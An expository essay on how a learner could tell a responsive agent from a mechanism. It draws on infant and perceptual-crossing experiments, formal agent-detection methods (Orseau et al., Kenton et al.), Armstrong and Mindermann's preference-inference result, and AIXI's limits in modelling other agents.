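The reward at each step is $-H(S \mid h_t)$, the negative entropy of the robot's belief about whether an agent is present. The more certain the robot is, the higher the reward, and it is equally high whether the robot is certain of an agent's presence or absence. Entropy is 1 bit when the robot considers presence and absence equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when it is 99% sure either way.

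Butko and Movellan then computed the policy that maximises this reward over time. It came out as a huge table, but a simple rule predicted its choices with 98.5% accuracy. The robot should vocalise if the response period after its last vocalisation is over and

$$\frac{\text{Var}(K_2)}{n_2} > 9 \times \frac{\text{Var}(K_3)}{n_3},$$

where each variance measures how uncertain the robot still is about that rate, and $n_2$ and $n_3$ count the steps it has observed in each period. In other words, it should stay silent until it knows much less about the response rate than about the background rate. Butko and Movellan think the factor is as large as 9 because vocalising is expensive. While the robot hears itself it learns nothing, and afterwards it has to keep quiet for the whole response period.

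The robot has to plan ahead because a vocalisation yields no information until later, whereas silence always yields a little about the background. A robot that considered only the next step would never vocalise.

Butko and Movellan compared this policy with an infant from the 1986 experiment, whom they call Baby-9. In 43 seconds Baby-9 vocalised seven times, at intervals of 3.6 to 10.3 seconds, with an average of 5.83. Their simulated robot, which received a response to each of its vocalisations, vocalised six times in 43 seconds, at an average interval of 5.92. It started with a 1% probability that a responsive agent was present, and by the end it was almost certain that one was. According to Movellan, most people who watch the video think Baby-9 has worked out that something is responding after about 25 seconds, by the third or fourth vocalisation.

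The two averages are very close, but the comparison involves a single infant, whose behaviour had struck the researchers as remarkable. He timed his vocalisations about as well as possible for this purpose, but the result doesn't show that infants generally do, or that this was his purpose. He might also have paused because he was enjoying the reply.

Butko and Movellan also installed the policy on a small humanoid robot, which took up an attentive posture when it estimated that someone was responding and a bored one otherwise. In ordinary offices, it reliably detected within three or four vocalisations whether a responsive person was present, and in noisy poster sessions it needed a few more. They report these results as demonstrations and do not give error rates.

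### What the robot learned and what it already had

An infant presumably does not compute an optimal policy, so Butko and Movellan also tested whether reinforcement learning could find one. They used temporal difference learning, which improves its estimate of how good a situation is by comparing that estimate with those for the situations that follow. They allowed 60,000 vocalisations, based on 200 a day for ten months. This was enough for the robot to learn to plan up to 12 steps (about 10 seconds) ahead, while planning 20 steps ahead would have required about 700,000. Even with the shorter horizon, the policy learned after 60,000 vocalisations gathered information more than 99.5% as well as the best policy with a horizon of 50 steps.

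The robot used reward only to learn when to vocalise, not to discover that other agents exist. It already had the variable $S$, the three periods and the formula for updating its beliefs, and it used the model to predict what it would hear next. Movellan says he built the causal model by hand. He thinks discovering such a model is a harder problem that might take months or years of data, and he assumes that ten-month-olds have solved it. He expects that unsupervised learning could find the two patterns of activity, with and without a responsive agent, but leaves this to later work. In both, activity changes just after a vocalisation because the robot hears itself, and it changes again a little later only when a responsive agent is present.

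The robot's reward is also internal, because it depends on the robot's beliefs about $S$. A robot without that variable could not receive it. The learner at the two doors gets its reward from the doors, which gives it no reason to find out whether the light responds to it. In RESPONSIVE SOURCE the best policy is to pick the lit door whenever there is one, which wins about 62% of rounds. A learner that knew the light depended on its errors could not do better. It could make errors on purpose to get more lights, but each error loses it a whole point and raises its chance of winning the next round only from 53% to 77%.

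A robot that correctly infers $S = 1$ has detected a responsive source, which is not necessarily an agent. "Responsive agent present" means only that the response and background rates differ. Butko and Movellan call the names of the two hypotheses mnemonic labels and point out that their approach does not require the concept of people or of minds.

### Two people looking for each other

In Butko and Movellan's simulations, the agent responds to the robot but is not looking for it. When both sides are looking for each other, each one's attempts also give the other evidence. *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) studied this with an experiment now known as perceptual crossing. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the experiment in detail.

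Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms. Each moved a cursor along an invisible line by moving a mouse left and right. The line was 600 pixels long and its ends joined up to form a circle. Whenever the cursor touched something, the person felt a touch on a finger of the other hand, which was either on or off and felt the same whatever the cursor had touched. Each person could encounter three things, all four pixels wide:

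- the partner's cursor, in which case both people felt the touch;
- a moving lure, which copied the partner's movements exactly at a distance of 50 pixels but could not feel anything;
- a fixed object, which only one of them could feel.

The experimenters told participants that there were a fixed object, a moving object and a partner, and asked them to click when they judged that they had met their partner. They did not explain that the moving object copied the partner's movements. Because the two moved identically, they differed only in that the partner could respond to being touched.

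Ten pairs took part. Lenay and Stewart sorted their clicks by what had caused the touches in the two seconds before:

| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Participants could tell moving things from the fixed object, but the last row of the table suggests that they could not tell their partner from the lure. Relative to how often they touched each one, they clicked at least as readily on the lure as on their partner. Two thirds of their clicks were correct because most of their touches came from the partner.

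Lenay and Stewart explain this by how people search. When the cursor touches something, people tend to reverse direction and go over it again. If two cursors meet, both people feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting. If a cursor meets the lure, only one person feels it. The partner, who has felt nothing, carries on, and the lure moves away with them. Contact between two people who are both searching therefore tends to last, and contact with the lure tends to break off. People soon notice that the fixed object is always in the same place. A person who clicks on whatever keeps coming back without staying in one place will usually be right. This depends on how both people move, so neither needs to be able to tell the partner from the lure on their own.

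*Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami, 2014) reports critics' objection that clicks at random times would have produced much the same result, since the participants spent so much of their time in contact. The clicks therefore don't show that the interaction became part of anybody's thinking. The objection seems right for the question of what a learner can infer. Each person's behaviour was sensitive to the other, and this sensitivity kept them together, but their clicking doesn't show that either of them tracked which of the moving things was responsive.

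### Later versions of the experiment

In their follow-up, Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three things a different sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell) and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to which thing. In the last of four sessions, 85% correctly identified their partner's sound. Someone who had identified the fixed object and guessed between the other two would be right half the time. The sounds evidently helped people remember which contacts tended to last. Froese and colleagues point out that people could have identified their partner's sound just by noticing which of the two moving things they heard more often. The learner at the doors would be in a similar position, because its observations also arrive as distinct symbols. But it has only one symbol for each light, no matter who or what turned the light on.

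Froese and colleagues suspected that the original participants had failed to recognise their partners because nobody had given them a reason to cooperate. They told 17 pairs to work as teams and help each other, with a point for each correct click and a point off for each wrong one. Players could click only once in each one-minute trial and did not find out whether they had been right, so they could not learn from the score. These players did distinguish their partner from the lure. The probability of a click after a single contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the lure and 0.20% for the fixed object. An earlier simulation had predicted that cooperation would help.

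Players also took turns more, with one moving while the other waited, before successful clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, turn-taking averaged 0.23 before clicks in trials where both players were right, 0.14 where only one was, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. This fits Butko and Movellan's model, in which a robot that keeps vocalising cannot learn whether anyone is responding. A person who keeps moving has the same problem, because it is hard to tell whether a contact came from their own movement or the other's.

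*The Feeling Is Mutual* (Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with ten new pairs, and 72% of the players' clicks were correct. After each click, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence. They reported a clear experience for 44% of correct clicks when the partner had also clicked correctly, but for only 20% when the partner had not, barely more than the 16% for wrong clicks. Players' sense of their partner's presence depended mostly on whether both had recognized each other, and much less on whether their own click was correct.

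The most recent study, *Dancing together in virtual space* (Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), collected written descriptions of the experience from 54 people. One described the contact as "like leading and being led at the same time", and another as a game of catch. Wagemann and colleagues left the analysis of the behavioural data for later, so the study doesn't add to the evidence on how well people discriminate.

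All of these participants knew from the start that they had a partner, so the experiments test whether people can locate another agent, not whether they can discover that one exists.

### Simulated agents on the same line

Simulated agents do not start with this knowledge, but their designers can easily build it into the reward. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) criticise earlier simulations of perceptual crossing for this reason. Those simulations evolved agents by selecting the ones that stayed close to the other agent, or that clicked when close to it. Calculating the score required knowing which object was the other agent. Fernando and colleagues call this an "oracle" and wanted to do without it.

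Their agents used reinforcement learning. At each step an agent perceived only its position, whether it had just touched something, its last action and its last reward, and then moved left, moved right or stayed put. This setup resembles the two-door example, except that the reward again came from inside the agent. Each agent also had a small neural network that predicted, with confidence $p$, whether the agent would touch something at the next step.

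One version of the reward encouraged curiosity. A correct prediction earned $1-p$, where $p$ was the agent's confidence in that prediction, and a wrong one earned $p^n$, which was large only when the agent was confident. An agent could therefore do well by seeking situations where it made confident predictions and was still surprised. Agents with only this reward did not come to prefer interacting with each other, even though another agent seems like an ideal source of such surprises, because it is partly but never completely predictable.

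They did with rewards that Fernando and colleagues designed to capture mutual understanding. One was for imitation. An agent earned it if it produced a pattern of touches by moving and then felt the same pattern while standing still, as it might if the other agent had copied it. The agent could also earn a reward by copying a pattern itself. Another version rewarded agents for influencing and being influenced, measured by the mutual information between their own actions and the touches they felt while waiting.

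An agent can calculate all of these from its own history, without an oracle. But the designers put a good deal of their own knowledge about interaction into the reward by choosing patterns that another agent is much more likely to produce than a fixed object or a lure. Butko and Movellan's model also relies on its designers' knowledge. Their robot sought out a responsive agent with only information as its reward, but the information had to be about $S$. Fernando and colleagues' curious agents only had to predict the next touch, and they showed no particular interest in each other. The two designs differ in too many ways for this to be conclusive, but it suggests that curiosity in general may not be enough to lead a learner to other agents.

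### Mirrors and pianos

*Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) begins with an objection to treating contingency as evidence of an agent. A mirror image and a piano both respond to everything a person does, but neither is another agent.

One reply is that these things respond too consistently. Beier and Carey describe Watson's suggestion that infants from about four months prefer things that respond to their actions often but not always, which would direct them towards people and away from their own reflections. Movellan and Watson cite a study by Bigelow in which infants of four to five months responded most to strangers who were about as responsive as their mothers, and less to those who were more or less responsive. Other researchers add that the responses should come in turns, as in a conversation.

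This would rule out the piano, but probably not a piano with a few broken keys. In the two-door example, a light that comes on after 90% of errors is highly but imperfectly contingent on them, whether a person or a faulty relay controls it.

Beier and Carey's experiments kept the contingency the same and varied the human behavior around it. Infants of 12 to 13 months watched a man interact for a minute with a faceless furry object that beeped and flashed. The beeps followed the same pattern in every condition. In one condition he talked to the object and smiled at it, and it beeped after each thing he said. In another he clapped his hands at it playfully, and in a third he knocked two sticks together with a neutral expression, with the same pauses for the object to respond. In the baseline condition he looked at the floor and did nothing. Then the object turned to one side, and the researchers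 measured how much longer the infants looked in that direction than in the opposite one.

| What the man did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Talked and smiled | 2.56 and 2.10 (two groups) |
| Clapped his hands and smiled | 2.05 |
| Knocked sticks together, looking at his hands | 0.07 |
| Knocked sticks together, looking at the object | −0.49 |
| Nothing | −0.20 and −0.40 (two groups) |

The infants, 25 in each group, followed the object's turn after the conversation and the clapping game but not after the sticks, even though the object had been just as responsive to the sticks. The clapping result is less secure than the conversation result, because it was not significant when Beier and Carey counted looks instead of measuring their duration.

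Adults showed a similar pattern. Beier and Carey showed 89 of them a green version of the object with no animal features, then asked why it had turned. After the conversation, 11 of 19 answered in psychological terms, saying for example that the object was looking at something or wanted something. Only 2 of 17 did so after the sticks, as did 2 of 17 after the object had responded to the flashing lights of another strange object. When the man talked to an object that did not respond, 6 of 20 did. Contingency therefore mattered mostly when it was part of what looked like a social exchange.

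These experiments are consistent with Watson's, and with Movellan and Watson's, because the infants were watching the object respond to somebody else. Beier and Carey note that infants have treated an object as an agent when it responded directly to something they did, and that this holds for a wide range of actions, including leg kicks, glances and vocalisations. They conclude that people probably use different mechanisms for contingencies they experience and contingencies they observe. An infant who is only watching can't try things out on the object, and so has to rely more on what social interactions usually look like.

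The learner at the doors can try things out, but it has never seen a conversation or a clapping game, so it can't use the context that helped Beier and Carey's participants. It can observe only when and where the lights appear and how they relate to its own choices and rewards. A relay could produce the same pattern as a teacher. To tell them apart, the learner would need a source whose behaviour is better explained by a goal than by a fixed rule.

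## Telling an agent from a mechanism

Suppose the RESPONSIVE SOURCE could be either a WIRED DEVICE or a TEACHER. The WIRED DEVICE is a relay that detects whether the learner's last choice was rewarded and which door will give the next reward, and controls the light by the rule given earlier. The TEACHER is an agent that wants the learner to choose the rewarded door and has chosen the same rule to help it do so.

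As long as the learner keeps using the lights, an agent and a mechanism behave identically, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses stays at 1 no matter how many rounds the learner observes.

The learner needs a situation in which the WIRED DEVICE and the TEACHER would behave differently. To find one, it has to work out what the source would do if it had a goal.

### The intentional stance

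The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats agency as a question of how best to predict a thing's behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance predicts it from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts the thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern what it does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas physics does. The policy network is the opposite case. Although it only reacts to the current position, describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

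A thermostat falls between an agent and a mechanism, because the descriptions "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short and accurate. The WIRED DEVICE is similar, since "turn on the light after an error" is about as simple as "get the learner to choose the rewarded door".

### Scoring the two descriptions

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$, and considers two families of hypotheses. Devices are rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Agents are goals, each of which predicts whatever outputs would serve it. The observer averages the predictions within each family:

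$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

The $w$'s are prior weights, and $\pi_u$ is the behaviour one would expect from an agent with goal $u$. Each family has a prior probability of one half, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

The observer finds $\pi_u$ using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions at every step. It assumes that an agent takes one of these with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another action with probability $\varepsilon$. Because it does not know how error-prone the agent is, it averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

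If exactly one action is best at each of 20 steps and the system always takes it, this average is 1/21. With four equally likely goals, the probability of the behaviour under the whole agent family is then at least 1/84. A system that chose at random among four actions would produce the same 20 steps about once in a trillion attempts.

The experiments took place in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze, where the experimenters steered a yellow triangle past walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. The device family had rules that chose the next move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. This gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules, and Orseau and colleagues also allowed for rules with random errors. The likelihood ratios follow from the log-likelihoods they report:

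| What the triangle did | More probable as | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | more than 250 million |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | device | more than 30 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the shortest 36 | agent | about 98,000 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | agent | about 700 trillion |
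| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

The results mostly match what a person would say about these paths. The triangle that took a roundabout route still counts as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get to a balloon so hard to reach. Neither family fits random movement well, but the observer has to choose one and slightly prefers the device.

The result for the triangle that changed goals shows how much the inference depends on the observer's starting hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues gave the agent hypotheses a small probability of switching goals at each step. Without this addition, the same path would have favoured a device by about a trillion to one.

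Their observer also starts with a map of the maze, a list of possible goals and a way of computing the best route to each. The learner at the doors has none of these. Its own reward is the only thing it knows can go well or badly, so "the learner gets rewarded" is a natural goal to try first.

Suppose again that 16 of 20 lights appear over the paying door, and that the learner follows them. Lighting the paying door is then the best action for a source that wants the learner to be paid. The source took it 16 times out of 20, and the agent formula gives this sequence a probability of

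$$\frac{1}{21} \times \binom{20}{16}^{-1} = \frac{1}{21 \times 4845} = \frac{1}{101{,}745}.$$

A device that lights the paying door at some unknown fixed rate gives exactly the same probability as a helpful agent to where the lights appear. The calculation that could distinguish a wall-follower from a balloon-seeker therefore cannot use the lights' positions to distinguish even FIXED MECHANISM from a helpful agent.

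### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the approach of Orseau and colleagues because, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal cannot describe them more briefly than a rule does. It also objects that the approach considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do if circumstances changed. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

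Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

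$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes it slip most of the time.

Their algorithm changes one part of the system at a time and records which other parts adapt. It then checks whether each adaptation happens because of its consequences. If nothing the mouse does can affect where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the position of the cheese. If its choice still changed when the cheese moved, the cheese would be causing that change directly, as wind turns a weathervane.

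Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies the agents' decisions and goals under three demanding assumptions: the agents always act optimally, experimenters can change every part of the system, and the agents can learn about the changes.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning stop adapting after training, so they count as agents only when taken together with the training process.

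Kenton and colleagues find that their algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent in a game where a human and a robot share a single goal. Similarly, if a teacher cared only about the learner's reward, the algorithm would identify turning on the light as a decision but assign it to the same agent as the learner's own choices. Kenton and colleagues hope that future work will solve this problem.

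MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of degree. They calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would, and they allow for every level of competence. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19,$$

and one that always does so scores 0.69.

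If the learner follows the lights, their position also scores 0.19 per light for the goal of getting the learner rewarded. The score is the same in FIXED MECHANISM as when the TEACHER controls the lights. Over 20 lights, it amounts to a factor of $e^{20 \times 0.193} \approx 47$, the likelihood ratio that earlier favoured a fixed mechanism over noise. This is evidence that the lights are not random, but not that the source would do anything else if the lights stopped working.

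### Ignoring the light

The learner cannot rewire the source, but it can change its own behaviour. A light helps only if the learner uses it. If the learner stops reacting to lights, the TEACHER no longer gets the effect it wants, but the WIRED DEVICE's rule is unchanged.

Suppose the learner ignores the lights for a while and chooses doors at random. A goal-directed source might notice this and try a sound instead, which the learner would perceive as a new symbol. Say that it does so with probability 0.7. It might also fail to notice, give up or have no way of making a sound. The WIRED DEVICE makes a sound only through some fault, with probability 0.01. If the source switches to sound, the likelihood ratio is

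$$\frac{0.7}{0.01} = 70$$

in favour of a goal-directed source. If it does not switch, the ratio is 0.3/0.99, or about 3.3 to 1 in favour of the device.

A learner that started with even odds between the TEACHER and the device would be almost 99% confident in the TEACHER after the switch. If it had started out thinking the TEACHER was a thousand times less likely than the device, it would be only about 7% confident.

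The learner also has to know how often the source makes sounds when the lights are working. If the source switches channels just as often while the learner is following the lights, the switching is not evidence of a goal. The figure of 0.01 applies only if the learner has already ruled this out.

Another test is more like the rewired heater. The learner could reverse its response and always choose the unlit door. The WIRED DEVICE would keep lighting the rewarded door 80% of the time, so the learner would lose most of those rounds. A TEACHER that noticed the change would start lighting the unrewarded door.

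If the TEACHER were as accurate as before, each light over the losing door would be four times as probable with the TEACHER as with the device, and each light over the paying door a quarter as probable. If eight of ten lights were over the losing door, the likelihood ratio in favor of the TEACHER would be $4^{8-2} = 4096$. This evidence is much stronger because the TEACHER would have to do the opposite of what the device's rule requires.

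Both tests reduce the learner's reward. Choosing at random wins only half the rounds, and choosing the unlit door wins fewer until the source adapts. Since the learner gets no reward for finding out what the source is, it might run such a test only by accident.

### A device built to switch

An engineer could build a device with an extra rule, such as "if the learner ignores ten lights in a row, use sound". If this device switches exactly as often as the TEACHER would, the likelihood ratio returns to 1. If the learner then ignores the sounds too, another rule could cover that case. For any finite series of tests, some device would have produced the same results.

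Conversely, a goal can be found for any deterministic device. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) models a goal together with an environment that the device "believes" it is in, and proves that every deterministic behaviour is the only best one for some such combination. The proof uses a trivial goal, because we can always suppose the device believes that any deviation from what it does would permanently destroy its chance of success.

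McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, because being optimal for some goal does not distinguish agents from anything else. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. But they acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better, and they doubt that the trivial one would ever be useful.

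The learner has to tell the two apart using its prior over descriptions. Suppose each extra rule takes ten bits to write down, and the learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every bit. A device with one extra rule then starts out 1,024 times less likely than the original WIRED DEVICE, and one with three extra rules about a billion times less likely. The TEACHER's description stays the same length, because trying another channel when the first one fails follows from wanting the learner to succeed. McGregor and colleagues' trivial goal has no advantage under such a prior, because writing it down requires listing the entire behaviour.

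This advantage is limited. Instead of adding rules one at a time, a device could contain a general procedure for working out which output would lead the learner to the rewarded door. Orseau and colleagues point out that, under a prior based only on program length, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of such a procedure. The learner's odds in favour of an agent therefore cannot grow without limit, however many tests it runs. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which would weaken this limit.

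I would not worry much about the limit. A device of this kind selects its outputs based on a goal and what it has perceived, so it can be both a mechanism and an agent. Even the device with a list of extra rules would be evidence of agency somewhere, if Kenton and colleagues are right to include the process that created it, because somebody probably wrote those rules to help learners succeed.

The more serious problem is how the learner could have a short description of a goal. Orseau and colleagues gave their observer a planner, a list of goals and a prior probability of one half for agents. A learner that can only represent rules from inputs to outputs would need a separate rule for everything the TEACHER might do, so the TEACHER would be no simpler to describe than the device. But a learner that already plans how to get its own rewards could use the same planner to work out what the source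 would do.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to establish what the system is. It matters less to the learner, which can still test whether the model with a goal predicts more of what the source will do next. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) looks for a measurable condition that any agent must meet. Such a condition could rule out the WIRED DEVICE if the device failed it, but meeting it would not prove that the source was an agent.

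### How infants infer an unseen agent

Human infants seem to infer unseen agents without running tests like these. In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey repeatedly showed infants a beanbag flying over a low wall onto a stage, but hid the throw. After the beanbag landed, a human hand came onto the stage, either from the side the beanbag had come from or from the opposite side. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, so an infant who had inferred a thrower should look longer when the hand came from the opposite side.

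A control group of infants saw a toy train roll onto the stage in place of the hand. In another experiment, the flying object was a furry puppet with eyes and legs, which the infants had already seen jumping around by itself.

| Age, flying object and what appeared | Opposite side | Same side |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, beanbag, hand | 8.1 s | 6.1 s |
| 12 months, beanbag, train | 7.7 s | 7.6 s |
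| 12 months, puppet, hand | 12.1 s | 14.5 s |
| 10 months, beanbag, hand | 10.5 s | 8.4 s |

Sixteen of the 20 twelve-month-olds in the first group looked longer when the hand came from the opposite side. With the train, the side made no difference, so the infants had not simply learned that everything moving comes from one side. The puppet did not lead infants to expect a hand, presumably because it could have jumped over the wall itself. Half of the ten-month-olds had played with the beanbag beforehand and half had only looked at it. This did not affect the result, so the infants had not just learned during the session that beanbags go with hands.

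The experiments don't show why infants treat a hand, but not a train, as a possible cause. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey suggest three explanations: hands are the right shape for throwing, infants have often seen hands move things, or infants already think of hands as pursuing goals.

*Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007), a follow-up, gives some evidence against the first two. Infants of nine and a half months used the position of a hand, or of a puppet they had never seen before, to predict how a beanbag would move, but they did not use the position of a toy train. A new puppet is neither familiar nor especially good at throwing. Even seven-month-olds used the beanbag's motion to infer the position of a hand, though not of a toy block.

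These infants knew that beanbags do not move by themselves and that people throw things, and they used this knowledge to infer where a familiar kind of agent was. The learner at the doors has no such knowledge and no reason to think that lights need somebody to turn them on.

An agent can also leave traces after it has gone. Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010), in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, found that by twelve months infants associate agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder. According to Yale Scientific, a curtain came down in front of some blocks, and behind it either a plain ball or a ball with eyes ordered or disarranged them. Later experiments compared a human hand with a robotic one. The association persists into the preschool years, and Newman and colleagues think it reflects a general understanding that agents affect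 the world differently from objects.

Older children can infer more from such traces. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 four- to six-year-olds pictures of dressers with different drawers left open. The children could match the pictures to what the person who opened the drawers knew, such as whether that person knew exactly where an object was or had no idea.

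Order would not help the learner much in telling an agent from a mechanism at the doors. A light that usually matches the rewarded door is orderly, but so is the FIXED MECHANISM. Infants can use order as evidence of an agent because a rolling ball rarely leaves blocks in order, but the learner has no experience of which kinds of things produce reliable lights.

A helpful teacher may also be harder to recognise than a hostile one. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* describes two experiments in which six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw. The infants treated the claw as an agent after it had blocked somebody's goal, but not after it had helped or had made the same movements without helping or harming anyone. The likelihood ratios don't justify this difference, since a light that is over the wrong door 80% of the time is as far from random as one that is over the right door 80% of the time.

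### Which goal, if any

A learner convinced that it was dealing with an agent would still have to work out what the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to determine this. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward function to that policy.

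The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward;
- the agent wants to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes at every step, and does it;
- the agent wants to avoid exactly that, and always picks the worst option by its own standards.

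They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner yields the same policy and adds almost no complexity. In the door example, a helper who lights the right door 80% of the time is about as simple an explanation as a saboteur who tries to light the wrong door and usually fails. The saboteur would also pass the tests above, because it would switch to sound or move the light in the same mistaken way. More observations can't distinguish the two, even in new environments.

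I think this weakens the inference that there is an agent at all, but only to a limited extent. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing amounts to the WIRED DEVICE, but it is simple only if the policy itself has a short description. For a source that adapts in many different ways, the shortest description of its policy may well be a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. The explanation then still includes the goal, as part of the planner.

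The learner can therefore have good evidence that the source's outputs depend on how they affect the learner's success. But it cannot conclude from that evidence alone whether the source is trying to help or hinder it, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows. It can still follow the lights, since they are right 80% of the time whatever the source intends.

To get further, the learner needs assumptions about what agents tend to want or how well they plan, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some assumptions of this kind that they did not learn from observation, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The learner starts with none. It could assume that the source plans about as well as it would in the source's place, but only if it can represent another agent that plans as well as it does.

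## Modelling another agent as capable as oneself

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner, cannot represent another agent that plans as well as it does.

### AIXI and its hypotheses

Of all the environments that a computer program could simulate, AIXI gives more weight to the simpler ones. To predict what it will perceive, it averages over all of them:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

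- $a_{1:t}$ are the learner's actions in the first $t$ rounds, and $e_{1:t}$ are its percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward.
- $\nu$ is one hypothesis about the environment, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability of those percepts under that hypothesis if the learner takes those actions.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all the hypotheses.
- $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, so every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight.
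- $\xi$ is the resulting mixture, which contains everything AIXI believes.

After each round, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It considers all possible future actions and percepts, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under $\xi$.

Some hypotheses start out extremely unlikely, but none starts with a probability of zero. Suppose the responsive source takes 300 more bits to describe than the fixed mechanism. If nine in ten rounds fit the responsive source, as in the earlier calculation, AIXI would still reach even odds between the two after about 565 rounds.

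AIXI could learn to predict any teacher that runs on an ordinary computer, no matter how clever, because such a teacher is a program. This argument does not apply when the teacher is another AIXI, because AIXI cannot run on an ordinary computer.

### Why AIXI cannot represent another AIXI

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, trace the problem to the fact that AIXI's behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its own set of hypotheses. The argument has four steps:

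1. For every hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$, some program can approximate the probabilities from below, with estimates that keep rising towards the true value. The mixture $\xi$ also meets this condition.
2. AIXI must also choose the best action, which means comparing expected rewards that it can only approximate. It never finds out how far off its estimates are, so if two actions look about equally good, no finite amount of computing may settle which is better. AIXI's choices therefore do not meet the condition.
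3. If a second AIXI controls the light, the probability of each light depends on that AIXI's choices. The environment as a whole then fails the condition too, so it is not in $\mathcal{M}$.
4. A hypothesis outside $\mathcal{M}$ has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so no amount of evidence can raise it.

The theorem that normally guarantees accurate predictions no longer applies, though AIXI could still predict the other AIXI well if some hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ comes close to its behaviour.

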